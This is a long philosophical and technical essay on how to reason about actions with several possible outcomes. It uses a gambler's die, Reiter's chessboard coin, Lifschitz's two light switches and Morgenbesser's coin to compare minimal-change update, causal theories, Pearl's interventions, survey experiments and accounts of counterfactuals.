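Suppose a die is lying on a table with the three facing up. There are six basic facts about it, "it shows one", "it shows two" and so on, and "exactly one of these facts holds" is a protected sentence. Rolling the die has the effect "it shows one, two, three, four, five or six".

This effect already holds, so the state in which the die still shows three satisfies it without changing any facts. The state in which the die shows four differs from the present state in two facts, because "it shows three" has become false and "it shows four" has become true. Every other new face also requires two changes. The unchanged state is therefore the only possible result, and according to the possible models approach, rolling a die that shows three always produces a three.

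Minimal change misleads the gambler. If the die shows three, she will conclude that she is certain to lose 1 by rolling, and if it shows six, that she is certain to win 12. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj (1998) describe the general problem in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*. Under minimal change, an action does nothing if its effect already holds, so an action that should be unpredictable becomes predictable once the present state is known.

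The mistake is harder to see if a cup covers the die. The gambler then has to consider six possible states, and the results together include all six faces. But each face results only from the state in which the die already showed it, so the approach still implies that if the die under the cup shows six, it will show six after the roll.

The approach works if the croupier is holding the die and no face counts as showing, because each face then requires one new fact, so all six remain possible. However, this depends on how we describe the die. Suppose a computer stores the face as a binary number, with 000 for no face, 001 for one, 010 for two, 011 for three, 100 for four, 101 for five and 110 for six. Starting from 000, a three changes the last two digits, while a one changes only the last digit and a two changes only the middle digit, so the three is no longer minimal. Five and six are ruled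 out for the same reason. The die can now land only on one, two or four, and the gambler can never win. Winslett admits that her approach depends on the choice of language but doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, although in this example it determines whether the gambler can win.

Raymond Reiter's chessboard example shows that minimal change can rule out possible outcomes even when the effect doesn't hold beforehand. In the version in *Gricean Belief Change* (Delgrande, Nayak and Pagnucco 2004), somebody throws a coin onto a board with black and red squares. Before the throw, the coin touches neither colour. Afterwards it touches black, red or both. Minimal change excludes touching both, because that changes two facts, and touching only black or only red changes just one of them. Yet a coin half as wide as a square will cross a line, and so touch both colours, about three quarters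 of the time (ignoring the edges of the board). The excluded outcome is therefore by far the most likely one.

Reading "or" exclusively is sometimes right. Delgrande and colleagues imagine someone who believes that both students in the flat upstairs are out, and then hears household noises from there. That person can reasonably conclude that just one student is home. This case differs from the coin toss because the person is correcting a belief about the flat, while the coin actually moved.

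### Updating and revising

We update a description when the world has changed, for example because a robot did something, and revise it when we get new information about a world that has stayed the same. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) draw this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, and argue that the standard rules for revising beliefs need drastic modification before they can describe updating.

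Doherty and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Winslett. We know that either a book or a magazine is on the floor, but not both. If somebody tells us that the magazine is on the floor, we can conclude that the book isn't. But if a robot puts the magazine on the floor, we learn nothing about the book. To see why, we consider the two possible states separately. If the book was on the floor, both are there now. If the magazine was already there, nothing has changed and the book is still somewhere else.

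Evaluating an action requires updating, so a gambler who doesn't know which history she is in should work out F(h, t, roll) for each history h she considers possible. She should not treat "I roll" as evidence about which history is actual, because that kind of reasoning leads people to avoid petting kittens.

But choosing to update doesn't bring back the missing faces, because Winslett's approach is already a way of updating. The problem comes from one of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for updating, which requires the description to stay the same if it already implies the new sentence. This rule makes sense for revising. Someone who sees that a die shows three has no reason to change her mind when she hears that it shows a number from one to six, but she does have a reason if someone rolls the die.

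Doherty and colleagues give up this rule and three others. One of the others fails because discovering that an action had a certain outcome is different from having performed an action that was bound to have it. This difference matters for any action with several possible outcomes. Suppose there is a book on the table but no magazine, and we tell a robot to remove the book, add the magazine, or do both. If we then learn that something is still on the table, the magazine must be there, but the book may have gone. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rule implies that the book is still there, just as it would be if we had only told the robot to add the magazine.

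Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compare ten update methods and find that most violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules. They approve of this, because they think all but one of the violated rules are undesirable. They also argue that a method should not turn "or" into "one or the other but not both", and they find only two methods satisfactory. *Updating Knowledge Bases with Disjunctive Information* offers two ways of handling "or" that do satisfy the rules. These might be enough for the chessboard, but no method that satisfies all the rules can handle the die on the table correctly, because the rules require the die to go on showing three.

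### Releasing the facts that may change

A straightforward repair is to stop counting changes in the facts that the action affects. Doherty and colleagues release these facts and require every other fact to stay the same. Any state that satisfies the effect and matches the present state on the unreleased facts is then a possible result. For the roll, we release the six facts about the face and get all six faces, while the lamp stays on. For the coin on the chessboard, we release contact with black and contact with red and get all three results.

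Doherty and colleagues first rewrite the description of the effect to remove any fact that makes no difference to whether the description is true, and then release the facts it still mentions. Without the rewriting, the answer would again depend on wording. "The die shows a face, and the lamp is on or off" means the same as "the die shows a face", but it also mentions the lamp, so releasing every fact it mentions could let the roll switch the lamp off.

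This precaution causes another problem. Suppose we describe a coin by the single fact "it shows heads" and say that flipping it has the effect "it shows heads or it does not show heads". This sentence is true whatever the coin does, so the rewriting removes the only fact in it, nothing is released, and the coin never turns over. We can avoid this by treating heads and tails as two separate facts, or by naming the released facts directly instead of deriving them from the effect. Some formalisms have a special predicate for naming them. According to *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, the predicates "release" and "occlude" serve the same purpose for simple random actions.

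Side effects are a further difficulty. In an example by Vladimir Lifschitz, a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Both switches are up, the light is on, and somebody pushes the first switch down. Minimal change allows two results. Either the light goes out or the second switch moves down by itself. Doherty and colleagues find that releasing facts gives the same two results, so they add causal rules to express that the switches control the light and not the other way round.

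### Minimizing what the action causes

Causes have a more central role in Fangzhen Lin's theories. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin 1995) introduces a predicate Caused(p, v, s), meaning that something causes the fact p to have the truth value v in the state s. This distinguishes a fact that merely holds from one that something has made true. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions* (Lin 1996) extends the idea to actions with more than one possible result. We now assume that as little as possible is *caused*, and that facts nothing has affected keep their old values.

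This works for the die because a roll causes it to show some face. If the die shows three both before and after the roll, the roll has still caused the second three, so rolling a three involves as much causation as rolling a four. The six separate facts are easier to handle as a single fact, the face, with six possible values. *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* develops causal theories for facts of this kind.

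If we say only that throwing the coin causes contact with black or contact with red, minimizing what the throw causes leaves just one of them and again rules out contact with both. We have to state what the throw causes in each possible result, including the one where it causes contact with black and no contact with red.

Combining chance with side effects is also harder than handling either alone. In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, Herzig and Varzinczak report that the main approaches that attach causes to facts all fail on actions with both chance outcomes and side effects. The roll in the die game is such an action, since it determines the face by chance and the face determines the payout. Herzig and Varzinczak suggest specifying which facts each action can influence, so that an action may allow a fact to change without forcing it to.

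### Listing the outcomes

Boutilier and Friedman take a more direct approach and require the description of an action to list every possible outcome. If an agent flips a coin she is holding, the outcomes are heads and tails, and in both she no longer holds the coin. Anything an outcome doesn't mention stays the same in that outcome. This assumption applies only after we have separated the outcomes, so it can't eliminate any of them.

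Listing whole outcomes instead of individual facts preserves the connections between facts that vary together. When somebody forces a closed door, it may stay closed, open silently, or open and set off the alarm. If we say only that the door may be open or closed and that the alarm may be ringing or silent, we get four combinations, including one in which the alarm rings while the door stays closed. Similarly, if we let the die's face and the gambler's winnings vary separately, she could roll a two and win 12, unless we added a rule to connect them. A list of six outcomes, each with a face and a payout, doesn't need such a rule.

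A list also says more than an "or" sentence. "Rolling causes the die to show one, two, three, four, five or six" is true of a fair die, but it is also true of a die so heavily loaded that it can only land on two. There are 63 nonempty sets of faces that fit the sentence, and six of them contain a single face. According to Boutilier and Friedman, an "or" sentence expresses ignorance about what the action can do, while a list of outcomes says that the action really can turn out in any of these ways, at least at the level of detail we have chosen. Lin similarly doubts that there is an absolute line between actions with one possible result and actions with several, because a more detailed description may turn one kind into the other. (Delgrande and Levesque, in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, go further and treat all such uncertainty as a matter of what the agent knows.)

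Bornscheuer and Thielscher (1997), in *Explicit and Implicit Indeterminism*, also list alternatives, and they explain why a theory should not pick just one for each state. In their example, spinning the cylinder of a gun leaves the gun loaded or unloaded at random. Suppose a function assigns a single result to spinning a loaded gun, and the first spin leaves it loaded. The gun is then in the same state as before, so every later spin must also leave it loaded. They therefore use a relation that links a state and an action to several possible next states. For the same reason, a die that shows three and lands on three again should still be able to show any face on the next roll.

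They record which alternative happened. If somebody loads the gun, spins it and shoots at a turkey, and the turkey is still alive, the spin must have left the gun unloaded. A theory that kept only the list of possibilities could not support this conclusion.

### Where to keep the change small

The die may seem to cause trouble only because Winslett compares states rather than histories. A state does not record the roll. The die looks the same whether it has just landed on three or has been lying there all evening, so the smallest change that satisfies the effect is no change at all. In a history, the roll is an event. If h is the history in which the gambler declines to roll while the die lies on the table showing three, then h contains no roll and cannot belong to F(h, t, roll).

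This helps but isn't enough, because among the six histories in which she rolls, the one that ends with another three is still the most similar to h. Minimal change will again rule out the other five faces unless the closeness order gives this similarity little or no weight, as Lewis's does.

Minimality therefore has to apply to the departure from the history, not to the results of the action. The gambler's past should stay as it was, apart from whatever small change is needed to make her roll. After that, the probability of a face should not depend on whether it resembles the one that was already on the table.

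The drawback is that closeness alone no longer determines what a roll might lead to. Ginsberg and Smith hoped that a programmer could state the main effect of an action and derive the rest by minimal change, but for a die somebody has to specify which faces are possible. Boutilier and Friedman put this information in the description of the action, Halpern and Moses in the environment's protocol. In more recent work, such as *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains*, the environment reacts to what the agent does, and the agent may not know how the environment will react.

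## Actions that can be carried out in several ways

A list of six outcomes for a die roll can describe two situations. If radioactive decay determines how the die lands, the same exact hand movement can produce any of the six faces. With an ordinary die in a deterministic world, each exact movement can produce only one face, and the list has six outcomes only because "roll the die" covers thousands of slightly different movements.

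Such a coarse description causes trouble for minimal revision, because a closeness order can rank the movements as well as their results. Suppose the gambler declines to roll while her fingertips are resting against the die. The movement that departs least from this is a nudge that tips the die onto its next side. If only the closest histories count, "if she had rolled" means "if she had nudged it", which is not what anyone asking about a roll has in mind, and the face that comes up depends on how the die was lying.

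### Flipping heads without knowing it

Delgrande and Levesque assume that the world is deterministic, so for them every action with several outcomes is like rolling the ordinary die. An agent who flips a coin performs one of two more specific actions, flip-heads or flip-tails, and doesn't know which until she looks. They call "flip" a virtual action, by analogy with a computer's virtual memory. A program can use a virtual address as if it were real, while the machine keeps the data somewhere else. Similarly, the agent intends to perform "flip" but actually performs flip-heads or flip-tails.

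Alt(a₁, a₂, p, s) means that an agent who intends to do a₁ in situation s may actually do a₂, with plausibility level p. Higher levels are less plausible. For a coin, flip-heads and flip-tails both have level 0, a flip that fails might have level 1, and a coin that lands on its edge might have level 2. These levels are much like Halpern and Moses's ranks, since the agent believes whatever holds in all the situations at level 0.

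This also covers failed actions, because a failure is an implausible way for an attempt to turn out. Suppose an agent knows that a light is on and toggles its switch twice. Each toggle works at level 0 and fails at level 1, and the levels add up, so she gives level 1 to a single failure and level 2 to a double one. She therefore believes that the light is on. Then she sees that it is off. The light would be on if both toggles had worked or both had failed, so she concludes that exactly one failed, without knowing which. If she had also given level 1 to the possibility that the light was off to begin with, she would have another equally plausible explanation, in which both toggles worked.

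Delgrande and Levesque concede that determinism is false if quantum theory is right, but they consider it a very useful approximation for everyday reasoning. This approximation does little harm for an ordinary coin. For the radioactive die, though, no hand movement corresponds to "roll-six". The difference between roll-six and roll-two lies in an atom that has yet to decay, so the six specific actions are just the six outcomes renamed.

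Even with an ordinary die, it isn't clear which specific action to consider when the gambler declines to roll. She neither intended nor performed any of them, and she could not have chosen roll-six even if she had wanted to. F(h, t, roll-six) has one member, but F(h, t, roll) must still have all six. The levels don't help her compare the six either, because they are too coarse to distinguish a fair die from a moderately loaded one. Delgrande and Levesque mention that probabilities could replace the levels.

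They also suggest separating the actions an agent might really perform from those she thinks she might perform. A poor darts player may believe that he always hits the board. The outcome set for his throw should still include misses, although he will ignore them when he decides whether to bet on himself.

### Adding the missing detail

We can also ask how much detail a supposition needs before it has a definite answer. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) provides a simple setting for this question. A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with certain factors. Each possibility has a value for every factor, and choosing one value for each factor picks out exactly one possibility.

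Take a deterministic version of the die game with two factors. One is what the gambler does, which can be declining, throwing gently or throwing hard. The other is whether the die starts with the six on top or underneath. Together they give 3 × 2 = 6 possibilities, and we can suppose that the payoffs are as follows:

| | Six on top | Six underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Throws gently | 12 | −1 |
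| Throws hard | −1 | 12 |

Whether an event happens may depend on only some of the factors. Garrabrant calls these factors the event's history, but we already use that word for a complete course of events, so we call them the event's "background". The background of "she rolls" is the first factor alone, since the die's starting position has no effect on whether she rolls.

Garrabrant calls an event *counterfactable* if it screens off its own background from everything the agent cares about. This means that once we know the event happened, learning more about its background doesn't help us predict anything that matters to her. If she cares about money, "she throws gently" passes this test, but "she rolls" fails because knowing how hard she threw would still help us predict her winnings. To suppose a counterfactable event, we change the factors in its background so that it happens and leave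 all other factors the same. If the gambler declined while the six was on top, she would have won 12 by throwing gently.

How specific an event must be to be counterfactable depends on what the agent cares about. If the gambler only wanted to avoid touching a die, "she rolls" would be specific enough. If she cared about every difference between possibilities, an event would be counterfactable only if it fixed the exact values of some factors and left the rest completely open.

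When an event isn't specific enough, Garrabrant proposes replacing it with a more specific one. Evidential and causal decision theory then become two rules for finding the replacement. The first recommends the act that would be the best news, as measured by conditional probability, and the second recommends the act that would bring about the best results.

Yudkowsky's kitten example shows how they differ. One factor is whether a person has toxoplasmosis, and the other is her rule for responding to the kitten. There are four possible rules: always pet it, never pet it, pet it only if she is infected, and pet it only if she is not infected. The two factors together give eight possibilities, and she pets the kitten in four of them. The background of "she pets it" contains both factors, because two of the rules depend on her health.

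The evidential method selects the whole background, both her health and the rule, at random, using the probabilities given that she pets the kitten. With Yudkowsky's figures, she then has a 20 per cent probability of being infected, even if we started from a possibility in which she was healthy. If we average over all starting possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, the result is the same as ordinary conditional probability.

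The causal method replaces "she pets it" with "her rule is always to pet it". The background of this event is the rule alone, so her health stays as it was. In general, the method makes the act happen in a causal diagram regardless of what normally influences it.

Both methods add details only from the original event's background. Without this restriction, we could make any event specific enough by describing the entire world.

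The two theories agree when every option is already counterfactable. Suppose the person is choosing between the rules "always pet it" and "never pet it". The factors are independent, so which rule she follows is no evidence about her health, and conditional probability and intervention give the same answer. More generally, it doesn't matter how we fill in the remaining details of an event if they make no difference to anything the agent cares about.

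Garrabrant thinks that both methods are wrong in general and that finding the right event requires looking at how the agent reaches her decision. Suppose two people with similar psychology each have to decide whether to cooperate. Some of the reasoning behind one person's choice also occurs in the other, and some is hers alone. The evidential method changes all of this reasoning, and the causal method changes only her act. Garrabrant expects the right answer to lie between these but has no general way to find it.

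One objection is that real events have enormous backgrounds. Light crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so almost anything that happened on the planet before an event could have influenced it. A counterfactable event might then have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some time.

Garrabrant replies that an agent can take what she already knows as given. Two prisoners deciding in separate cells can hold fixed everything that happened before the guards separated them, which leaves much smaller backgrounds. The agent can also use a simplified model of the world, and she can treat counterfactability as a matter of degree, adding details until the event screens off nearly everything relevant. This seems reasonable for the prisoners, but it helps less with a die, because a tiny change in the throw can change which face lands up. The gambler would have to add far more detail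 than she could control, and the event would then no longer be one of her options.

### Either of the other two restaurants

Many causal models let us suppose only specific actions. As in Gallow's models, we suppose an action by giving a variable a definite value, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). We can do this for several variables at once, but "X is x₁ or x₂" doesn't specify which value to give X.

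Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* illustrates the difficulty with an example. Some people have had a terrible meal and think they should have asked their taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. The question is whether the food would have been better if they had.

When taxi drivers choose the restaurant, they take 80 per cent of customers to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent each to restaurants 2 and 3. If we rule out restaurant 1 and keep the other two in proportion, customers are equally likely to end up at either. But suppose one driver in ten is paid by restaurant 3 to take everyone there, and the rest go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. The overall percentages are the same as before, but if we now rule out restaurant 1, the other drivers will all go to restaurant 2, so customers have a 90 per cent chance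 of eating there.

Imaging moves each history's probability to the closest histories that contain the action. It gives the second answer if we know about the two types. Pearl shows that using imaging amounts to assuming that whoever carries out the instruction first looks at the circumstances and then picks among the permitted actions in the usual proportions. A real driver might not do this, because someone who normally prefers restaurant 2 to restaurant 3 may choose differently when restaurant 1 is unavailable.

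The cautious alternative is to give a range. Suppose the food is good 80 per cent of the time at restaurant 2 and 30 per cent of the time at restaurant 3. The probability of a good meal is 55 per cent if the two restaurants are equally likely, and 75 per cent if we accept the story about the drivers. Without any assumption about how drivers respond, it could be anywhere between 30 and 80 per cent.

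A range of probabilities is useless for the ordinary die in a deterministic world. Each exact hand movement either guarantees a six or rules it out, so the probability of a six, had the gambler rolled, could be anything from 0 to 1. To get 1/6, she needs to know how likely she would have been to make each movement.

### Two switches and a light

Pearl assumes that both remaining restaurants count. On a theory of minimal change, one might be closer to what actually happened, and we would then ignore the other. *Breaking de Morgan's law in counterfactual antecedents* (Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang, 2016) used Lifschitz's light with two switches to test whether people reason this way.

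The 2,299 participants in an online survey read about a long hallway with a switch at each end and saw a wiring diagram. As in Lifschitz's version, both switches are up, and the light is on because they match. Each participant judged whether one of five counterfactuals was true, false or indeterminate, and also judged an obviously false sentence as an attention check. Champollion and colleagues discarded 38 per cent of the responses, mostly because participants failed the check, which left 1,425.

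| If ... | the light would be ... | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch A was down | off | 256 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| switch B was down | off | 235 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| switch A or switch B was down | off | 362 | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 372 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 200 | 22% | 32% | 47% |

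Most people seem to have evaluated the first two sentences by moving one switch and leaving the other alone. For "not both up", they apparently also considered moving both switches, which would leave the light on.

No closeness order can make the first two sentences true without also making the fourth true. In each of the closest histories where the switches are not both up, A is down or B is down. If A is down, no other history with A down can be closer, because the switches would not both be up in that history either. So this is also one of the closest histories with A down, and by the first sentence the light is off. The same reasoning applies if B is down. The light is therefore off in all these histories, which makes the fourth sentence true, but only 22 per cent of people accepted it.

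A further test makes it unlikely that participants were confused by the phrase "not both up". When Champollion and colleagues changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85 per cent agreed that it would be off if the switches were not both up.

"Not both up" is a coarse supposition, like "she rolls". There are three ways to make it true, and moving both switches is a larger change than moving one. If we keep only the closest of these, we rule out moving both, which people think is relevant, much as we rule out every roll except the nudge.

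Defenders of minimal change think that the word "not" is responsible. Schulz, in *The similarity approach strikes back*, keeps the closeness order but changes the account of negation. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, provide evidence for a similar view. They used a simpler story, in which twins called Arthur and Bill are trying to balance a see-saw, and found the same contrast as in the original experiment. They also found that people were much less likely to accept "if Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced" than "if Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced", although both describe the same move.

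Romoli and colleagues also asked participants to choose all the pictures that matched each supposition. Only 11 per cent included the picture with both boys on the right when the supposition put one boy "on the right". About half included it when one boy was "not on the left", and about three-quarters when the boys were "not both on the left". If "not" leads people to consider more possibilities even in the simple sentences, they may never accept both of the premises that create the problem for closeness. Champollion and colleagues found evidence against this explanation in a follow-up, where 75 and 65 per cent of people still accepted the two simple sentences when "not up" replaced "down". However, they had to discard 72 per cent of the responses, leaving only 36 for one sentence and 43 for the other.

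Romoli and colleagues prefer a theory on which "not both on the left" introduces three separate suppositions, one for each arrangement of the boys that it allows. Closeness is applied within each supposition, but isn't used to choose between them. The same approach would also work for the gambler, who could consider each way of rolling separately and change as little else as possible each time.

McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, obtained a similar result without using "not". In one of their three scenarios, two switches can each be up, in the middle or down, and a shaded area covers the top two positions. The light is on if switch A is in the middle and switch B is up or in the middle. Currently A is in the middle and B is down. Participants judged these sentences, among others:

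1. If switch B were in the shaded area, both switches would be.
2. If both switches were in the shaded area, switch B would be.
3. If switch B were in the shaded area, the light would be on.
4. If both switches were in the shaded area, the light would be on.

Every closeness order that makes the first three sentences true also makes the fourth true. Walters and Williams's argument about true antecedents relies on this principle. Of the 78 people whose answers McHugh and Klochowicz analysed, 39 answered the control questions correctly but accepted the first three sentences and rejected the fourth in at least one scenario. Overall, people who accepted the first three rejected the fourth 28 per cent of the time. Those who rejected it presumably imagined moving switch A to the top, which keeps it in the shaded area but turns the light off.

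Still, about 70 per cent of the judgements on the fourth sentence were "true", so many people left switch A where it was. McHugh and Klochowicz explain the disagreement with a theory McHugh had developed earlier. On this theory, we vary the part of the world that the if-clause is about, let events follow the laws from there, and keep the cases in which the if-clause is true. It is unclear whether "both switches are in the shaded area" is about switch A, which is already there. For "she rolls", the theory would presumably let her hand movement vary without favouring the nudge.

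A defender of closeness could reply that mentioning both switches makes people use a different order. This might save the theory as an account of English. But an agent comparing her options doesn't want the answer to change because somebody has described the same act differently.

Including every way of making a supposition true creates the opposite problem. Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that this happens in a theory Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion developed to explain the switches. He imagines someone among 90,000 fans at a Rolling Stones concert saying that the place would still be crowded if not everybody had come. This is surely right, but one way for not everybody to come is for nobody to come, so the statement isn't true under a theory that requires the consequent to hold in every case.

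Lassiter's solution is to weight each way of making the supposition true by its probability, given what we know about the causes. It would take an extraordinary coincidence for all 90,000 fans to stay at home independently, so that case has almost no weight. We know nothing about how people set the switches, so moving A, moving B and moving both get equal weight. The light is off in two of the three cases, so the probability that it would be off if the switches were not both up is 2/3. Lassiter suggests that this middling value may explain why so many participants answered "indeterminate".

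The same calculation works for the ordinary die. We weight each hand movement by how likely the gambler would have been to make it if she had rolled. A nudge gets very little weight, since people who roll dice in casinos seldom nudge them. If the movements that lead to a six have a sixth of the total weight, the probability that she would have won is 1/6, even though the result of each movement is fixed.

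## Chance events that the action does not influence

In the side bet, another player rolls the die, so the way the agent moves her hand doesn't affect the roll. She declines to bet on a six, a six comes up, and most people say that she would have won if she had bet. Philosophers call this case Morgenbesser's coin, after Sidney Morgenbesser, whose original example Michael Slote reported in 1978. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) describes someone who declines to bet on heads while a coin is in the air. The coin is indeterministic, so nothing up to that point settles how it will land. It lands heads, and it seems obvious that the bet would have won.

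We rely on judgements like this all the time. In an example of Edgington's, a rival wins a lottery decided by pure chance, in which he had one chance in a million. You could have scratched your nose just before the draw, but you didn't. Nobody thinks you should regret that, though you should if scratching would have left the result to chance again, because your rival would then almost certainly have lost.

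Halpern and Moses's definition gives the wrong answer here because the roll comes after the moment of choice. F(h, t, bet) contains six histories, one for each face, and she wins in only one of them, so "if she had bet, she would have won" is false. If the die had already landed under a cup when she declined, the roll of six would be part of the shared past, and the same definition would make the sentence true. Her bet has no effect on the die in either case, so it is odd that the sentence's truth depends on whether the die lands before or after she declines.

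Lewis's standards also have difficulty here. *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* (Schaffer 2004) compares two histories in which a small miracle makes the agent bet. In the first, the die shows a six and she wins 12. In the second, it shows a two and she loses 1. As in the declined roll, neither face needs a second miracle, so only approximate similarity could separate the two histories, and it doesn't clearly favour either. The first keeps the actual face of the die, while the second keeps her finances closer to what they actually were. Schaffer points out that adding consequences can tilt the comparison either way. If her win would somehow have led to a nuclear war, the history with the two would be far more similar to ours.

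### Which later facts to keep

A rule that keeps every later fact compatible with the action keeps too much. *A Counterexample to the Stalnaker-Lewis Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Tichý 1976) gives a counterexample. Jones always wears his hat in bad weather. In fine weather, he wears it or leaves it on the peg at random. Today the weather is bad, and he is wearing it. If the weather were fine, he might or might not be wearing it. But the rule implies that he would be wearing it, because a history in which he wears it matches ours in one more respect.

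Tichý thought that any sensible standard of similarity would keep the hat, because fine weather does not influence whether Jones wears it. But the hat is on his head today because the weather is bad, which seems a good reason not to keep it. The six in the side bet does not depend on the agent's refusal in this way.

Schaffer's repair counts agreement with the actual history towards closeness only in matters causally independent of whether the supposition holds. The die landing six then counts and the agent's winnings don't, so she would have won. Jones's hat doesn't count either, so he might or might not have worn it. The repair also explains why, if she had knocked the die while it was still rolling, we would say only that she might have won.

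The repair also helps with a case by Ryan Wasserman. A beetle sits in a sealed box with a button wired to a bomb. It never touches the button, and the box soon vanishes without trace. If the beetle had bumped the button, the bomb would have gone off. Lewis's original standards make this conditional false, because one small miracle could stop the signal in the wire, and since every other trace of the press was in the box, the rest of history would match ours perfectly. Under the repair, that match doesn't count toward similarity, because the absence of an explosion depends on the button.

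Schaffer also imagines a gambler who bets that a coin will not land tails a million times in a row, but it does. It seems clear that he would have won if he had bet on all tails. But if quasi-miracles such as this run make a history more distant, he would have lost. Schaffer instead holds fixed the outcomes that are causally independent of the bet, including the million tails, and can drop quasi-miracles altogether.

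The repair creates a problem for Lewis, who wanted to explain causation by means of counterfactuals. Very roughly, the spark caused the fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. If we have to know what causes what before we can evaluate the counterfactual, the explanation is circular. Edgington responds by giving up this way of explaining causation. Schaffer prefers to keep both accounts. He thinks the facts about causes and the facts about counterfactuals both depend on how events are arranged in the world, so we lose only a neat order of definitions, which concepts rarely have anyway. This may satisfy someone who wants to understand how the two ideas are related, but it is less useful to someone who hoped to work out what causes what by ranking histories, because they now need to know what causes what before they can rank them.

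It can be hard to tell whether a chance event is causally independent of an action. Suppose that the croupier rolls if nobody bets, but a colleague rolls if somebody does. The agent declines, and the croupier rolls a six. Had she bet, the colleague would have made a different roll, so we have no reason to keep the six, and we can say only that she might have won. Gallow's coin-tosser, who would have used the other hand, raised the same difficulty. The chance of a six is 1/6 whoever rolls, so comparing the chances before the roll would not show that the actual six depended on her declining.

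In *Morgenbesser's Coin and Counterfactuals with True Components* (2009), Walters finds a fault in the idea that independence is what matters. In the ordinary side bet, where the same player rolls in any case, Schaffer's rule keeps the six if we suppose only that she bet. But if we suppose that she bet and the other player rolled, the rule no longer keeps the six, because the six depends on the roll. It is hard to see how adding the roll to the supposition could make a difference when it would have happened anyway.

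Walters prefers another rule, which he finds in Jonathan Bennett's work. A later fact counts towards closeness if it comes about through the same causal chain as it actually did. This rule holds the six fixed in the side bet, whether or not the roll is mentioned, but not when a colleague takes over. It also holds the two fixed in the rolled-two case, although Bennett himself wanted the other faces to remain possible there.

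### Doubts about the verdict

Slote thought that Morgenbesser's judgement might be wrong, because the coin might have come up differently if the person had bet. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, defends this view with two games of poker. In the first, the dealer uses a shuffled pack. Doyle folds the three and five of clubs, and then the ace, two and four of clubs appear on the table, which would have given him an unbeatable hand. He is right to think that he would have won, because those cards were already on top of the pack. In the second game, a machine picks each card by a truly random process after the betting has begun. Doyle has the same thought, but Phillips says that he is mistaken, because keeping all the causes the same guarantees only the same probabilities. In Phillips's view, we feel otherwise because almost every game we know is like the first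 one.

On this view, Halpern and Moses's definition allows exactly the right six histories. Phillips also accepts that your rival would very probably have lost the lottery if you had scratched your nose. He says this sounds absurd because we would never have any use for such a thought. But people readily say "I would have won if I had bet" after the die has landed, though that thought is no more useful than the one about the lottery.

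The question matters for Edgington's suppositional view, which usually takes our confidence in a counterfactual from an earlier conditional probability. Before the roll, the probability of a six given a bet was 1/6. After a six is rolled, people are nearly certain that the agent would have won if she had bet. Edgington says that we can overrule the earlier probability in hindsight, since lucky guesses are sometimes right. Bennett objects that nothing in the world before the roll could have made "if she bets, she will win" the right thing to think. If Phillips is correct, the earlier probability was the right answer, so the problem does not arise.

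Goodsell offers a more surprising argument for the same side. Suppose that infinitely many coins, all causally isolated from each other, happen to land heads. Call a pattern normal if it contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, and pick any coin, c. Morgenbesser's reasoning supports the first of these statements:

1. If the *other* coins had landed in a normal pattern, c would still have landed heads.
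2. If *all* the coins had landed in a normal pattern, c would still have landed heads.

One coin can't change a finite count into an infinite one, so all the coins land in a normal pattern exactly when the coins other than c do. The two suppositions therefore hold in exactly the same histories, and under any single closeness order, the second statement is true if the first is. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so if the pattern had been normal, every coin would have landed heads, which would not have been a normal pattern.

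One could blame this on the use of infinity. Goodsell replies by putting the other coins inside a distant computer that prints YES if they land in a normal pattern and NO otherwise. It prints NO. Surely a coin on Earth would have landed the same way if the computer had printed YES. This claim looks like an ordinary Morgenbesser case, but it restates the first statement. Goodsell concludes that we can't say how Morgenbesser's coin would have landed.

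Alternatively, we could let equivalent suppositions have different consequences, as Kit Fine does. Schaffer's repair already makes closeness depend on the supposition, so he might be able to do the same. *Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021) also questions the usual verdict. It notes that this matters for Lewis because, if the bet would not definitely have won, the case gives us no reason to bring causation into the theory of counterfactuals.

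### A hidden variable for every die

Even if the usual verdict is right, we need an argument for holding the die fixed rather than some other fact. In *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, Nisan Stiennon imagines that you guess heads and a coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But we can also describe the situation by your guess and "guess XOR coin", which records whether the guess and the coin differ, as they do here. If we change your guess to tails and hold this difference fixed, the coin would have landed heads.

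This is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. With a fair coin, the chance that guess and coin differ is 50 per cent whatever you guess, so whether they differ is as statistically independent of your guess as the coin is. Schaffer makes a similar point against replacing causal independence with probabilistic independence. The philosopher Paul Noordhof disagrees and maintains that our judgements follow probabilistic independence wherever the two accounts give different answers.

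Stiennon calls any consistent way of matching actual and supposed outcomes a "thin" counterfactual. A "thick" concept singles out one of these matchings as right. For coins, we use our knowledge of causes to choose the matching. For uncertainty about mathematics, we have no comparable causal model, and Stiennon reported in 2018 that nobody had found a thick concept. One reader suggested holding the simplest quantity fixed, but admitted that we could just as well take "guess XOR coin" as basic and define the coin from it. Another observed that guessing aloud during the toss might disturb the coin, and Stiennon agreed that the guess should have come after the toss.

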